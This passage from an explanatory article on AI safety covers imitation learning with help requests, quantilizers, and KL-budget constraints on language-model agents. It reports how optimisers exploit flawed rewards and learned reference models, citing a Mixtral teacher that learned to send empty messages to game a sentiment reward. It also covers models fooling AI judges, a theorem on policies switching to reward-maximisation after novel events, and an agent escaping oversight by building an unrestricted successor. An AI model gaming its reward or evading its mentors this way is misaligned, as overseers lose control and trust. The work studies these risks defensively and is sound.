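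The guarantees are too loose to use as practical estimates. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers set α to 10⁻⁸. The true model then stays among the leading models with probability at least 99%. But with two available actions, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 5 × 10³¹, so the imitator could ask at every step of any job without exceeding it.

Results were much better in a toy simulation where a travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator had about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps where a client wanted a recommendation.

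The proofs assume that the imitator's list of models includes the person's true policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit is often unrealistic. The designers have to set α well below that policy's initial weight without knowing that weight. The ceiling on unlikely events also requires the world to respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. This assumption fails if a merchant treats automated emails differently from a clerk's.

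In its most general form, the list contains every computer program that could describe the person's choices. Nobody can compute this version exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method can tell which will ever produce an answer. The imitator becomes computable in principle, though hardly practical, if the list includes only programs that run within a set time limit. The person may then not match any program on the list.

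### The limit of a pure copy

A perfect copy does only as well as the person it copies. It may still be useful, since it can work at night, cost less than a clerk and free up most of the clerk's time. The firm can also choose to copy its best clerk. But if only one clerk in 10,000 would think of a way to halve the paper bill, the copy will find it in only about one run in 10,000. The firm could have the copy draw up 10,000 plans and use the cheapest, but that would be selecting for results again, and the cheapest plan might be the one that bankrupts the merchant.

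## Optimising a little at each step or once over the whole plan

A firm that picks the cheapest of 10,000 plans drawn from its copy of a clerk takes a limited risk. If clerks ruin a supplier in one run in a million and the copy is accurate, the chance that at least one of the 10,000 plans is ruinous is at most 1%. The firm can pick a ruinous plan only if one is on the list, so its risk is also at most 1%.

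Over a long job, an agent that picks the best of a few human options at every step can be far less cautious than one that optimises once over the whole plan, even though it looks more cautious.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

Jessica Taylor introduced the quantilizer in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A quantilizer starts with the probability that a human would choose each option, where an option can be a single action or a whole plan. It ranks the options by predicted score and keeps the best-scoring ones that make up a fraction *q* of the total human probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their human probabilities. With *q* = 1 it simply imitates humans, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes an optimiser that can choose only among things people sometimes do.

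Suppose clerks buy the year's paper in one of four ways:

| Plan | Saving | Clerks | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay with the usual merchant | 0% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask three merchants for quotes | 5% | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Sign a bulk contract | 10% | 4.9% | 49% | 90% |
| Order and cancel until the merchant fails | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

With *q* = 0.1, the agent keeps the ruinous scheme, the bulk contract and just enough of the three-quotes plan to make up a tenth of the human distribution. It then multiplies these shares by ten. The average saving rises from 1.8% to 7.7%, and the chance of ruining the merchant rises from 0.1% to 1%. With *q* = 0.01, the average saving is 12% and the chance of ruin is 10%. An optimiser would save 30% and ruin the merchant every time.

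No option ever becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is among people. If *P* is the human distribution and *Q* the quantilizer's, then *Q*(*a*) ≤ *P*(*a*)/*q* for every option *a*. Now give each option a hidden cost *c*(*a*), which the score leaves out and which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all the options gives

E_Q[*c*] ≤ E_P[*c*] / *q*,

where E means the expected value. The expected cost is therefore at most ten times the human one for *q* = 0.1 and at most 100 times for *q* = 0.01, as MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of Taylor's work, puts it. The designers don't have to know what the hidden costs are, only that clerks seldom incur them.

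Taylor also showed that no other method gets a higher expected score with the same guarantee. If an agent chose any plan *a* with probability above *P*(*a*)/*q*, all the hidden harm might come from that plan, and the guarantee would fail. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under this cap by giving the best plan as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers* calls this theorem the important part of the work. The theorem applies when designers can point to a safe policy but can say almost nothing about what would make other policies unsafe.

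Another reader there wondered why the agent should choose at random instead of always taking the option at the 95th percentile. Always taking one option is a problem because any exact long plan, even a harmless one, is very rare among people. An agent that always paid the same 11 of 50 invoices late would make that plan six trillion times as likely as it is among clerks, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

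A third reader suggested drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles, to avoid the extremes. In the table, discarding the top 1% would remove the ruinous scheme. But this helps only if the harm is concentrated at the very top. The reply was that the 85th to 95th percentile band probably contains bad options too. Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, found that cutting off the top can be the best choice when designers know the score is least reliable there.

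The simple guarantee depends on costs never being negative, but clerks also do good that the score ignores, and this counts as negative cost. If one clerk's plan in a hundred happens to rescue a struggling merchant and another one in a hundred ruins a merchant, with equal and opposite effects, the clerks' average cost is zero. The guarantee would then limit a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 to an expected cost of 100 times zero, which is still zero, yet the quantilizer might choose only the ruinous plans.

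*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that if the hidden benefit of any option is at most *b*, the guarantee still holds but loosens by (1 − *q*)*b*/*q*, or 99*b* for *q* = 0.01. The paper also shows that if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee.

### The same allowance at every step

If the firm quantilizes each action instead of the whole plan, the allowances multiply, as they do with the filter's threshold. Over *T* steps, a plan can become (1/*q*)ᵀ times as likely as it is among people. With *q* = 0.01 and 100 steps, this factor is 10²⁰⁰. If the firm quantilizes once over whole plans, the factor is 100, however long the plans are.

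A factor of 10²⁰⁰ guarantees nothing. If clerks ruin a supplier in one run in a million, the upper bound on the chance that the step-level agent does so reaches 100% after three steps, while the plan-level agent's stays at one in 10,000.

The firm could keep the total at 100 by shrinking the allowance for each step, which would require *q* = 0.01^(1/100), or about 0.955. The agent would then do almost no optimisation at each step, because it would discard only the worst-scoring 4.5% of what clerks do and otherwise act like a clerk.

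Two steps are enough to show the difference. Suppose clerks negotiate twice and each discount is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10%. A step-level quantilizer with *q* = 1/8 gets between 8.75% and 10% both times, which clerks manage in one run in 64. A plan-level quantilizer with the same *q* can get any pair of discounts that adds up to at least 15%, which clerks manage in one run in eight. The step-level agent scores better, with an average total of 18.75% against 16.7%. But if merchants can survive one discount of at least 8.75% and not two, the step-level agent makes them 64 times as likely to fail as clerks do, while the plan-level agent makes them eight times as likely.

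Step-level quantilizing is quite safe where harms simply add up and no action affects later ones. Suppose each curt email loses the firm a little goodwill, and 50 of them lose 50 times as much. The expected loss from each email is at most 1/*q* times what it would be if a human wrote it, so the expected total loss is also at most 1/*q* times the human total. The compounding matters when harm comes from a combination of actions, as with the merchant's cash. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent faces a similar choice again and again.

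A limit on each action can still allow any sequence of actions. In an extreme thought experiment, an agent buys or sells one share every minute, and people would do either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. No trade is more than twice as likely as it would be from a person, yet the trades together could spell out any program of a million bits, including a dangerous AI. The example is contrived, and a step-level quantilizer wouldn't write such a program unless its score happened to reward the right trades.

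### Fifty invoices, scored for lateness

In a more ordinary case, clerks pay each of the 50 invoices late with probability 0.1, and the score is the number of late payments.

At each invoice, paying late makes up the entire best-scoring tenth of the human distribution, so a step-level quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 always pays all 50 late. This plan is 10⁵⁰ times as likely under the quantilizer as among clerks, which equals (1/*q*)⁵⁰, the formula's worst case.

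A plan-level quantilizer ranks complete runs. The chance that a clerk pays exactly *k* invoices late is

P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* invoices out of 50. Adding these up from the top, clerks pay nine or more late in 5.8% of runs and exactly eight late in another 6.4%. The best tenth therefore consists of all the runs with nine or more late payments and about two-thirds of those with eight. The agent always makes at least eight late payments and on average about nine. Even with *q* = 0.01 it would average only about 11.

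Nine late payments out of 50 would annoy the merchant, but human clerks have paid that many late before. The agent also has no preference about which invoices to pay late, because the score depends only on how many are late. Its probability of paying all 50 late is at most 10⁻⁴⁹.

The firm could also split the plan-level allowance evenly over the steps. The factor of ten would then give *q* ≈ 0.955 per invoice, the same figure as before. The agent would pay each invoice late with probability 0.1/0.955, or 0.105, and make about 5.2 late payments per run. That is about a quarter of a late payment more than the clerks' average of five, whereas optimising once over the whole plan adds four under the same overall ceiling.

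### Adding up the divergence

KL divergence puts the same result on a scale where the steps add instead of multiplying. For agent *Q* and human distribution *P*, it is

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = Σ *Q*(plan) × ln[*Q*(plan)/*P*(plan)].

The KL divergence between whole plans is the logarithm of how many times likelier the agent makes a plan than the reference distribution does, averaged over the plans the agent follows. Since logarithms turn the product of the step ratios into a sum, this equals the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the situations the agent reaches.

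A quantilizer's divergence is at most ln(1/*q*), which is 4.6 nats for *q* = 0.01. A step-level agent can diverge by this much at each of 100 steps, or 460 nats in all, while a plan-level agent can diverge by at most 4.6 nats over the whole plan. Dividing 4.6 nats evenly among 100 steps gives 0.046 per step, which again corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.955. In the invoice example, the agent that always pays late diverges by 50 × ln 10, or 115 nats, while the plan-level agent diverges by at most 2.3.

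A KL budget for the whole plan is still a weaker limit than a quantilizer's, because it restricts only the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's and the clerk's probabilities for a plan, while a quantilizer limits the largest ratio. With a budget of 4.6 nats, an agent could pay all 50 invoices late in 4% of runs and behave like a clerk in the rest, which would use about 4.4 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could pay them all late with a probability of at most 10⁻⁴⁸.

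*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a family of measures that includes both. At one end of the family, the measure depends only on the largest ratio, and an agent that trades its score against this measure is a quantilizer. With the weaker measures, the agent may be much more likely than people to choose some options, as in the 4% case.

### Ranking whole runs in practice

Carey tested plan-level selection in 2019 on three simulated tasks where the proxy reward differed from the true score. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right at each moment. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward at the ankle. In the third, a pinball video game, the proxy was the game's own score, while the true score deducted points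 for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely.

People played the car task 901 times, the hopping task about 3,800 times and pinball 380 times, and these runs served as the human distribution. Carey ranked whole runs by proxy reward and trained small neural networks to copy only the top fraction, which ranged from a half down to a hundredth. He compared these networks with a pure imitator and with an optimiser trained on the proxy reward.

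The optimisers exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers got better true scores than the optimisers in every task. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did substantially better than the plain imitator, while those with larger *q* did barely better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

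The theory suggested a different pattern. Pinball was the only task where the hidden part of the score had an upper limit, so it was the only one with a useful guarantee. Carey points out that the networks saw only a sample of human play and copied even that sample imperfectly. Selection makes the sample smaller still, since the best tenth of the pinball records is just 38 games.

The optimisers were fairly easy to beat, since they could do things no person had done. The experiments also included no quantilizer that selected at every step, so they can't show how fast step-level allowances compound in practice. They do suggest that copying a small set of excellent runs is harder than the definition of a quantilizer makes it sound.

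Opinions differ on how practical it is to build a quantilizer. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design. One commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* thinks it should be easy to make one from a language model by drawing many answers and picking from the best, but expects it to perform too poorly to be of much use.

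### Building a safe plan out of steps

Some jobs need a plan that hardly any person would come up with. In a forum exchange about cutting off the top of the distribution, one participant was happy with a 99th-percentile plan for an AI that stacks blocks. But an AI meant to cure cancer can't keep to likely plans, because it must do something very unlikely for a person. The participant also warned that an agent that takes a 99th-percentile action at each of 100 steps is not following a 99th-percentile policy.

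Suppose a clerk's score varies independently from step to step along a bell curve, and an agent takes a 99th-percentile action at every step. Each of the agent's actions is 2.3 standard deviations above the clerk's average. Over 100 steps, the clerk's good and bad steps partly cancel. The agent has no bad steps, so its total ends up 23 standard deviations above the clerk's average total. A clerk would do that well about once in 10¹¹⁹ runs.

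The participant did not think this made the approach worthless, because it was meant to leave the human distribution and moderation at each step might have benefits that nobody understands well yet. That is possible, particularly in jobs where the total harm is mostly the sum of the harms from each step. But the argument for the approach would have to rely on the details of the job, because the quantilizer's guarantee no longer supports it.

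Gillen proposed a way to act step by step while keeping the plan-level limit. Drawing a whole sequence of actions in advance is impractical because an agent has to react to what happens. The product rule that splits human behaviour into steps can also split the quantilized distribution over whole plans. The agent draws its first action from this distribution, then its second given the first, and so on. If the split is exact, this is equivalent to drawing a whole plan.

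In the invoice example with *q* = 0.1, such an agent pays the first invoice late with a probability of about 18%. Once it has made nine late payments, it treats the remaining invoices as a clerk would. If it has made only seven late payments and one invoice remains, it pays that one late for certain. On its own, this last choice is as extreme as anything the step-level quantilizer does, but it is safe here because the agent has kept count and the total is still within the plan-level limit.

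At each step, the agent has to estimate the chance that a clerk carrying on from there would finish in the best tenth. This is a short calculation for independent invoices but a hard prediction for a year's purchasing, and small errors compound. If errors made each chosen action 5% too likely, a 100-step plan could become about 130 times as likely as intended (1.05¹⁰⁰).

A reader of Gillen's post, apparently Charlie Steiner, raised a similar doubt. Exact splits avoid the compounding but may be rare. Gillen agreed that the final distribution might be hard to split, but he expected to find many ways to split the human distribution approximately. He hoped to prove that some of them leave *q* unchanged or nearly so, though he had not yet worked on this.

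He also had a fallback, rejection sampling. The correct probability of any plan in the best fraction is its human probability divided by *q*. An agent can therefore draft complete plans by an approximate method, then discard some at random so that the rest have the right probabilities. This would correct the errors, but the agent can discard a plan only before carrying it out, so it would need a good simulation of how merchants respond. That brings back much of the difficulty that working step by step was supposed to avoid.

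Retraining can compound the allowance too. Gillen notes that generative models conditioned on a good result behave much like quantilizers. In *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, Karwowski and Douglas (2025) study models of this sort that produce actions one after another while aiming at a stated goal. They prove that retraining such a model on its own actions reduces a structural flaw in it and increases the reward it obtains. Retraining a quantilizer this way, however, would make the agent's own behaviour the standard instead of the clerks'. If each round kept the best tenth of the previous round's plans, a plan could be a million times as likely after six rounds as it was among clerks.

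### A few bits of output

A quantilizer's selection strength can also be measured in bits. Each halving of *q* adds one bit, so a quantilizer with *q* = 1/1,024 has ten. One critic used this to argue that quantilizers are nothing new, because a quantilizer with *n* bits does as well as a perfect optimiser that can output only *n* bits, up to a small constant number of bits.

The argument has two halves. First, a fixed random-number generator can produce a long list of plans from the human distribution. About one plan in 1,024 belongs to the best 1/1,024, so the first few thousand probably include one. The optimiser can specify it by its position in the list, which takes around 12 bits. Second, ten bits allow only 1,024 possible outputs. If the base distribution gives each of the corresponding plans a roughly equal share of probability, the best of them has a probability of around 1/1,024,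 and a quantilizer with a slightly smaller *q* will do at least as well. The critic judged quantilizers a failure because safety researchers had already considered controlling an AI by limiting its output and were mostly dissatisfied with the idea.

The equivalence in scores does not extend to the guarantee about harm. An optimiser with ten bits will always choose a ruinous plan if one of its 1,024 outputs leads to that plan and the plan scores best. A quantilizer with ten bits can make ruin at most 1,024 times as likely as it is among clerks. If clerks ruin a supplier in one run in a million, the quantilizer will do so in at most about one run in a thousand, however the plans are scored.

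The optimiser in the first half of the argument has roughly the same protection, because it picks from a list of human plans that rarely includes a ruinous one. The second half relies on the base distribution favouring plans with short descriptions, but a distribution of human behaviour may not. A programmer might describe a harmful plan in a few words, but if clerks follow it once in 10¹² runs, a quantilizer needs about 40 bits of optimisation to choose it reliably.

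With *q* = 0.01, a plan-level quantilizer has an allowance of 6.6 bits for the whole plan, less than one character of ordinary computer text. A step-level quantilizer has 6.6 bits at each step. Over 100 steps that adds up to 664 bits, or 83 characters, which is enough for a short command to a computer.

Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that the few bits of optimisation a plan-level quantilizer provides are worth the added work and risk. Drawing plans and keeping the best takes about 1/*q* draws, so each extra bit doubles the work. Any gain in power also weakens the safety guarantee, and Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more useful than the underlying model only to the extent that it is more dangerous. A commenter replied that the fair comparison is with an optimiser. A quantilizer is safer than an optimiser, provided the human distribution is safe and the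 task doesn't need much selection.

The number of samples required also helps explain why designers might prefer to select at every step. Suppose the firm can draw 10,000 actions from its model of clerks. It can draft 100 complete plans of 100 steps each and keep the best, which makes no plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under the model. Or it can draw 100 options at each of 100 steps and take the best each time. The second method will usually produce a much higher-scoring plan from the same number of draws, and it can make a plan up to 10²⁰⁰ times as likely.

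## When the standard of human behaviour is a learned model

The quantilizer's guarantee for whole plans assumes that the firm knows how likely clerks are to follow each plan. In practice the firm has only records of what its clerks did. It can train a model on these records to predict what clerks will do and keep the agent close to the model, but then even a limit on the whole plan can fail. An accurate model still gives a small probability to actions clerks would never take, and an optimiser can build its plan from those actions.

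Companies train language models in much the same way. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, designers typically train the model to maximise

reward − β × KL(agent‖reference model),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model is often an earlier version that learned to imitate example answers. The penalty therefore measures the agent's divergence from a model of the people who wrote the examples, which can differ greatly from its divergence from the people themselves.

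### Paying only for the first few steps

Suppose every clerk still pays each of the 50 invoices late with probability 0.1. The model has learned this almost perfectly, but it assigns probability 0.001 to the hypothesis that the clerk it is predicting always pays late. No such clerk exists, but the records don't rule one out. The table shows how much of its KL budget an agent uses by always paying late when the firm measures divergence from this model.

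| Invoice | Model's probability of late payment | Cost in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.29 |
| 2 | 11% | 2.22 |
| 3 | 18% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 55% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 92% | 0.09 |
| 6 to 50 together | over 99% each | 0.01 |

Under the learned model, the penalty for the whole plan is 6.9 nats, nearly all of it from the first four invoices. After those, the model predicts late payment from the history, so each further late payment adds almost nothing. If the standard is the behaviour of real clerks instead, every late payment adds 2.3 nats, however many came before it, and the total is 115 nats.

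An agent with a budget of 10 nats for the whole plan can therefore pay every invoice late in every run. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 and a score that counts late payments has at most a 10⁻⁴⁸ chance of paying all 50 invoices late if it uses the clerks' own probabilities, but a one in ten chance if it uses the model's.

A penalty has the same weakness. Suppose β is 0.1 and each late payment earns a reward of 0.05. Always paying late then earns 2.25 more than behaving like a clerk. If the firm could measure divergence from real clerks, the penalty would be 11.5, enough to deter the agent. The penalty for diverging from the learned model is only 0.69, so the agent still gains by always paying late.

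### Why closeness does not carry over

The model in this example is very close to the clerks, with KL(clerks‖model) at most 0.001 nats. The agent is 6.9 nats from the model but 115 nats from the clerks. If real clerks never paid late twice in a row, the agent's divergence from them would be infinite.

KL divergence averages over what the first distribution does, so it doesn't behave like an ordinary distance. Clerks almost never pay 50 invoices late, so the model's error about such runs has little effect when the firm compares clerks with the model. But when an agent pays all 50 late, the same error determines the result of comparing the agent with the model.

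Training to predict text makes this a general problem. As Cohen and colleagues note, such training aims to minimise the divergence of the source from the model. It therefore penalises a model heavily for ruling out something people do, but very little for giving a small probability to something they never do. An optimiser can choose that action in every run, whereas an imitator that samples from the model would choose it in perhaps one run in a thousand.

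Some other measures of closeness work less well than KL divergence. One is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of plans. A limit of 4% would allow an agent to follow the highest-scoring plan in 4% of runs, even if the model of people were perfect and no person ever followed that plan. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely. A finite KL budget at least rules out any plan with zero probability under the standard.

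### What happens in new situations

With enough records, the model could almost rule out the hypothesis that the clerk always pays late. But it can't rule out that the clerk behaves normally until the first invoice in a new currency arrives, and always pays late after that. Until such an invoice arrives, this second hypothesis predicts the records exactly as well as the true one.

Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor. Like the most general version of the imitator that asks for help, it considers every computer program that might explain the behaviour and weights each by how well it has predicted the behaviour so far. A program of *n* bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

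Their Theorem 1 states that when an event happens for the first time, some policy can earn almost the highest score available while diverging from the predictor, in total, by little more than the length of a program that describes the event and the goal.

In symbols, *h* is the history so far, *E* the unprecedented event, *U* the function that scores a whole run, ξ the predictor and *V*\*(*h*) the best expected score from here on. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For every *v* below *V*\*(*h*), there is a policy π with

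*V*^π(*h*) > *v* and KL(π‖ξ) < *K*(*U*) + *K*(*E*) + *K*(*v*ξ(*h*)) + *d* bits,

where *d* is a constant that doesn't depend on the event or the goal, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The third term is there because the optimiser in the proof needs a target at which to stop searching. A round number slightly below the maximum will do, which keeps this term small.

The proof starts with any program that has predicted the clerks well so far. A second program makes the same predictions until *E* happens, then predicts actions that maximise *U*. If the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second program starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Their predictions are identical until *E* happens, so earlier evidence cannot change that ratio. Once *E* happens, programs that predict score-maximising behaviour from then on hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the predictor's total weight. An agent that behaves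 this way therefore diverges from the predictor by at most Δ bits.

If Δ were 40 bits, this fraction would be about one in a trillion and the penalty for switching would be 28 nats. Averaged over the next million steps, that is 0.00003 nats a step.

The theorem holds even if the idealised predictor puts nearly all of its weight on extending ordinary behaviour to new situations, as it seems a good predictor should, because the agent needs only the remaining weight.

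The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so *K*(*E*) rises, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous sets of training data. The agent can also wait for a suitable event, because it uses none of its budget while it imitates the predictor.

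The theorem shows that a score-maximising policy can fit within the budget, but not that this policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues conclude that it is harmful by arguing that lasting near-maximum reward requires control over people, and by assuming that the agent is clever enough to work out how to gain that control.

The theorem also doesn't establish which budgets are safe. The constant *d* depends on the programming language, and no general method can compute *K*. A tight enough budget for the agent's entire lifetime would still constrain the agent, but would leave it little room to improve on the model.

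### Odd histories in actual language models

Ordinary language models, like Solomonoff predictors, can predict more oddity after an odd history. Models that write out their reasoning sometimes get stuck repeating the same passage. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that the probabilities for the next token look fairly normal when a loop begins, and that the model's predictions become more confident with each repetition. One explanation is that a few training texts repeat themselves many times, and a text that has already repeated itself is probably one of these.

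*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured a similar effect in agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the software usually adds the call and its error message to the agent's history so the agent can try something else. In six small models from four families, this made them more likely to repeat the failed call. The log-probability of writing it again rose by about 17 nats, or about one nat per token. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

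To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not make it less likely to do so, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect.

The models in that experiment were not selecting actions for reward. They had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the copied text influenced the larger ones less, so the effect may be much smaller in the strongest current models. But if the reference model behaves this way, an optimiser incurs a far larger penalty for doing an odd thing the first time than for repeating it.

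### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues tested whether an optimiser would exploit this. They used the base version of the language model Mixtral, which only predicts text. One copy wrote a student's side of a conversation, and another served as the base policy for an agent playing the teacher. After each student reply, a small model called DistilBERT rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

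Designers might hope that such a teacher would learn to be kind or encouraging, since people respond well to that. To keep it close to the base model, Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't find a workable strength. A weak penalty no longer restrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, and a strong one prevented it from learning anything. They therefore built a network that could not exceed a set limit on its total departure from the base model in each conversation. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned much less than the others.

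The 20-nat teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student then replied with empty messages too. DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Rewards add up over a conversation, and empty exchanges are short enough that they earn more in total than friendly ones. If a warm exchange earned 0.9 and took 40 tokens, for instance, only six would fit into a conversation, for a total of 5.4. If an empty exchange took eight tokens, 32 would fit, for a total of 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty exchanges.

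It used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which staying silent used little more. The 10-nat teacher's budget was too small to change the spacing or to make empty replies certain. It still used almost all of that budget to make empty replies more likely, with moderate success.

Cohen and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compare pairs of conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each teacher won.

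| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats v. base model | 15.3% v. 84.7% | 29.0% v. 71.0% |
| 20 nats v. base model | 11.3% v. 88.7% | 4.0% v. 96.0% |
| 20 nats v. 10 nats | 17.7% v. 82.3% | 14.3% v. 85.7% |

The margins of error are at most about five percentage points. More optimisation made the teacher simpler and worse, even though it never exceeded its budget.

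The experiment confirms only part of the theory. The agent redirected its base model towards silence, a simple behaviour, for a small, mostly one-off penalty. But the theorem relies on "maximise the score" being a short instruction, however complicated the resulting behaviour. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show that kind of failure. They also acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but regard it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction. They argue that if even such a predictor goes wrong, designers should be wary as real predictors become more careful.

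### Counting the total

Ten nats is a looser limit than it may sound, because *e*¹⁰ is about 22,000. An agent with this budget can do something in every conversation that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. With 20 nats, the figure is about one in 485 million.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the training text while staying within 10 nats of the model. They did not measure the divergence from people directly, so this conclusion depends on their judgement of how people behave.

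They also trained the agents on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average allowance per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though a smaller allowance per token might be expected to make the teacher's behaviour more normal. A longer conversation leaves more time after the switch, when silence uses little of the budget.

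They therefore advise developers to look at the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token. In the invoice example, if the agent always pays late, the average divergence is 0.14 nats per invoice over 50 invoices and 0.014 over 500. The average falls by 90%, though the agent pays every invoice late in both cases. A penalty summed over every token does count the total, but a developer who monitors only the average could easily miss the change in the agent's behaviour.

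Experiments with stronger models also show that averages can hide important differences. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions gave nearly the same probabilities at more than 83% of token positions under one training method, and more than 98% under another. The differences were largest, on average, near the start of an answer. When the team inserted a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's answers, the original recovered the gains from training. Inserting the original model's tokens into the trained model's answers removed those gains.

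The study shows that a few choices can redirect an entire answer while leaving most tokens as they were. It doesn't test whether training exploits a model's uncertainty about people, because these changes were useful and much of the text in a mathematical solution is predictable for any competent model.

The first of the two methods, DAPO, uses no KL penalty. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues described all cutting-edge language models as held to a predictive base policy. That description doesn't fit models trained with DAPO, whose designers have no KL budget to tighten.

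### Holding the agent to a cautious imitator

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to keep the KL budget but change the standard. They would measure divergence from the imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading models gives, and asks for help with the probability left over. The proof takes one line. If the person's true policy μ is among the leading models, the imitator ν satisfies ν(*a*) ≤ μ(*a*) for every action *a*, so

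KL(π‖ν) ≥ KL(π‖μ),

and an agent within its budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person.

In the invoice example, the imitator would keep both hypotheses if the designers set its threshold low enough. The lower of the two probabilities for late payment is 0.1, so each late payment again uses 2.3 nats, and a 10-nat budget allows only four in a row. The lower probability for paying on time is zero, because under one hypothesis the clerk never does. The agent therefore can't pay the first invoice on time by itself, so it asks the clerk. When she pays on time, the imitator discards the false hypothesis, and the agent can pay later invoices as she would.

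The agent must be free to take no action when the leading models disagree too much, and somebody must be available to answer the agent. Under these conditions, Cohen and colleagues hope the agent will be decently superhuman and not catastrophic.

The biggest drawback is that nobody knows how to build the imitator efficiently. Comparing several separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. For example, ten models trained on the same records could all be wrong about the first invoice in a new currency.

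### Putting the caution into the reward

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overestimating how good an answer is. The KL penalty greatly improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without any KL penalty.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate. This method outperformed a KL penalty in a range of experiments, and in mathematics tasks it stopped models from learning to fool an AI judge. Both results suggest that designers can reduce exploitation of a flawed score without holding the agent more tightly to human behaviour. Neither shows what happens after an unprecedented event, when the score may be as unreliable as the model of people.

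Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address that case in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its model of the world allows for a reward as low as −*L*, where *L* is large. After many good rewards, it expects them to continue as long as nothing new happens. When something new happens, it can't rule out a reward of −*L*. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor, who may be a person.

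With *L* = 1,999, for example, a 0.1% chance of receiving −*L* forever is enough to trigger the handover, because the expected value is then at most 0.999 − 1.999 = −1. An open-minded predictor's uncertainty about what people might do loosened the KL budget, but here similar uncertainty about what might happen next stops the optimiser.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if *L* is at least 2^(*K*(*E*)+*C*), where *C* is a constant, the optimising part of the agent never brings about an event *E* before a mentor does. Each additional bit needed to describe the event doubles the required *L*. If short programs could describe the mentors, the agent would also never take an action that every mentor would certainly avoid, which is close to what the cautious imitator achieves. A short program could hardly describe a clerk, so the result about events matters more for human mentors. The agent also learns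 to do about as well as its best mentor, while calling on mentors less and less often.

This design is also impossible to compute exactly, and no experiment has tested it yet. The agent treats good surprises like bad ones, so it may never reach a result that none of its mentors could reach. The mentors must avoid disaster even when they take over partway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without its restrictions, and a mentor who took over afterwards might be unable to stop it.

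## Similar actions that lead to different situations

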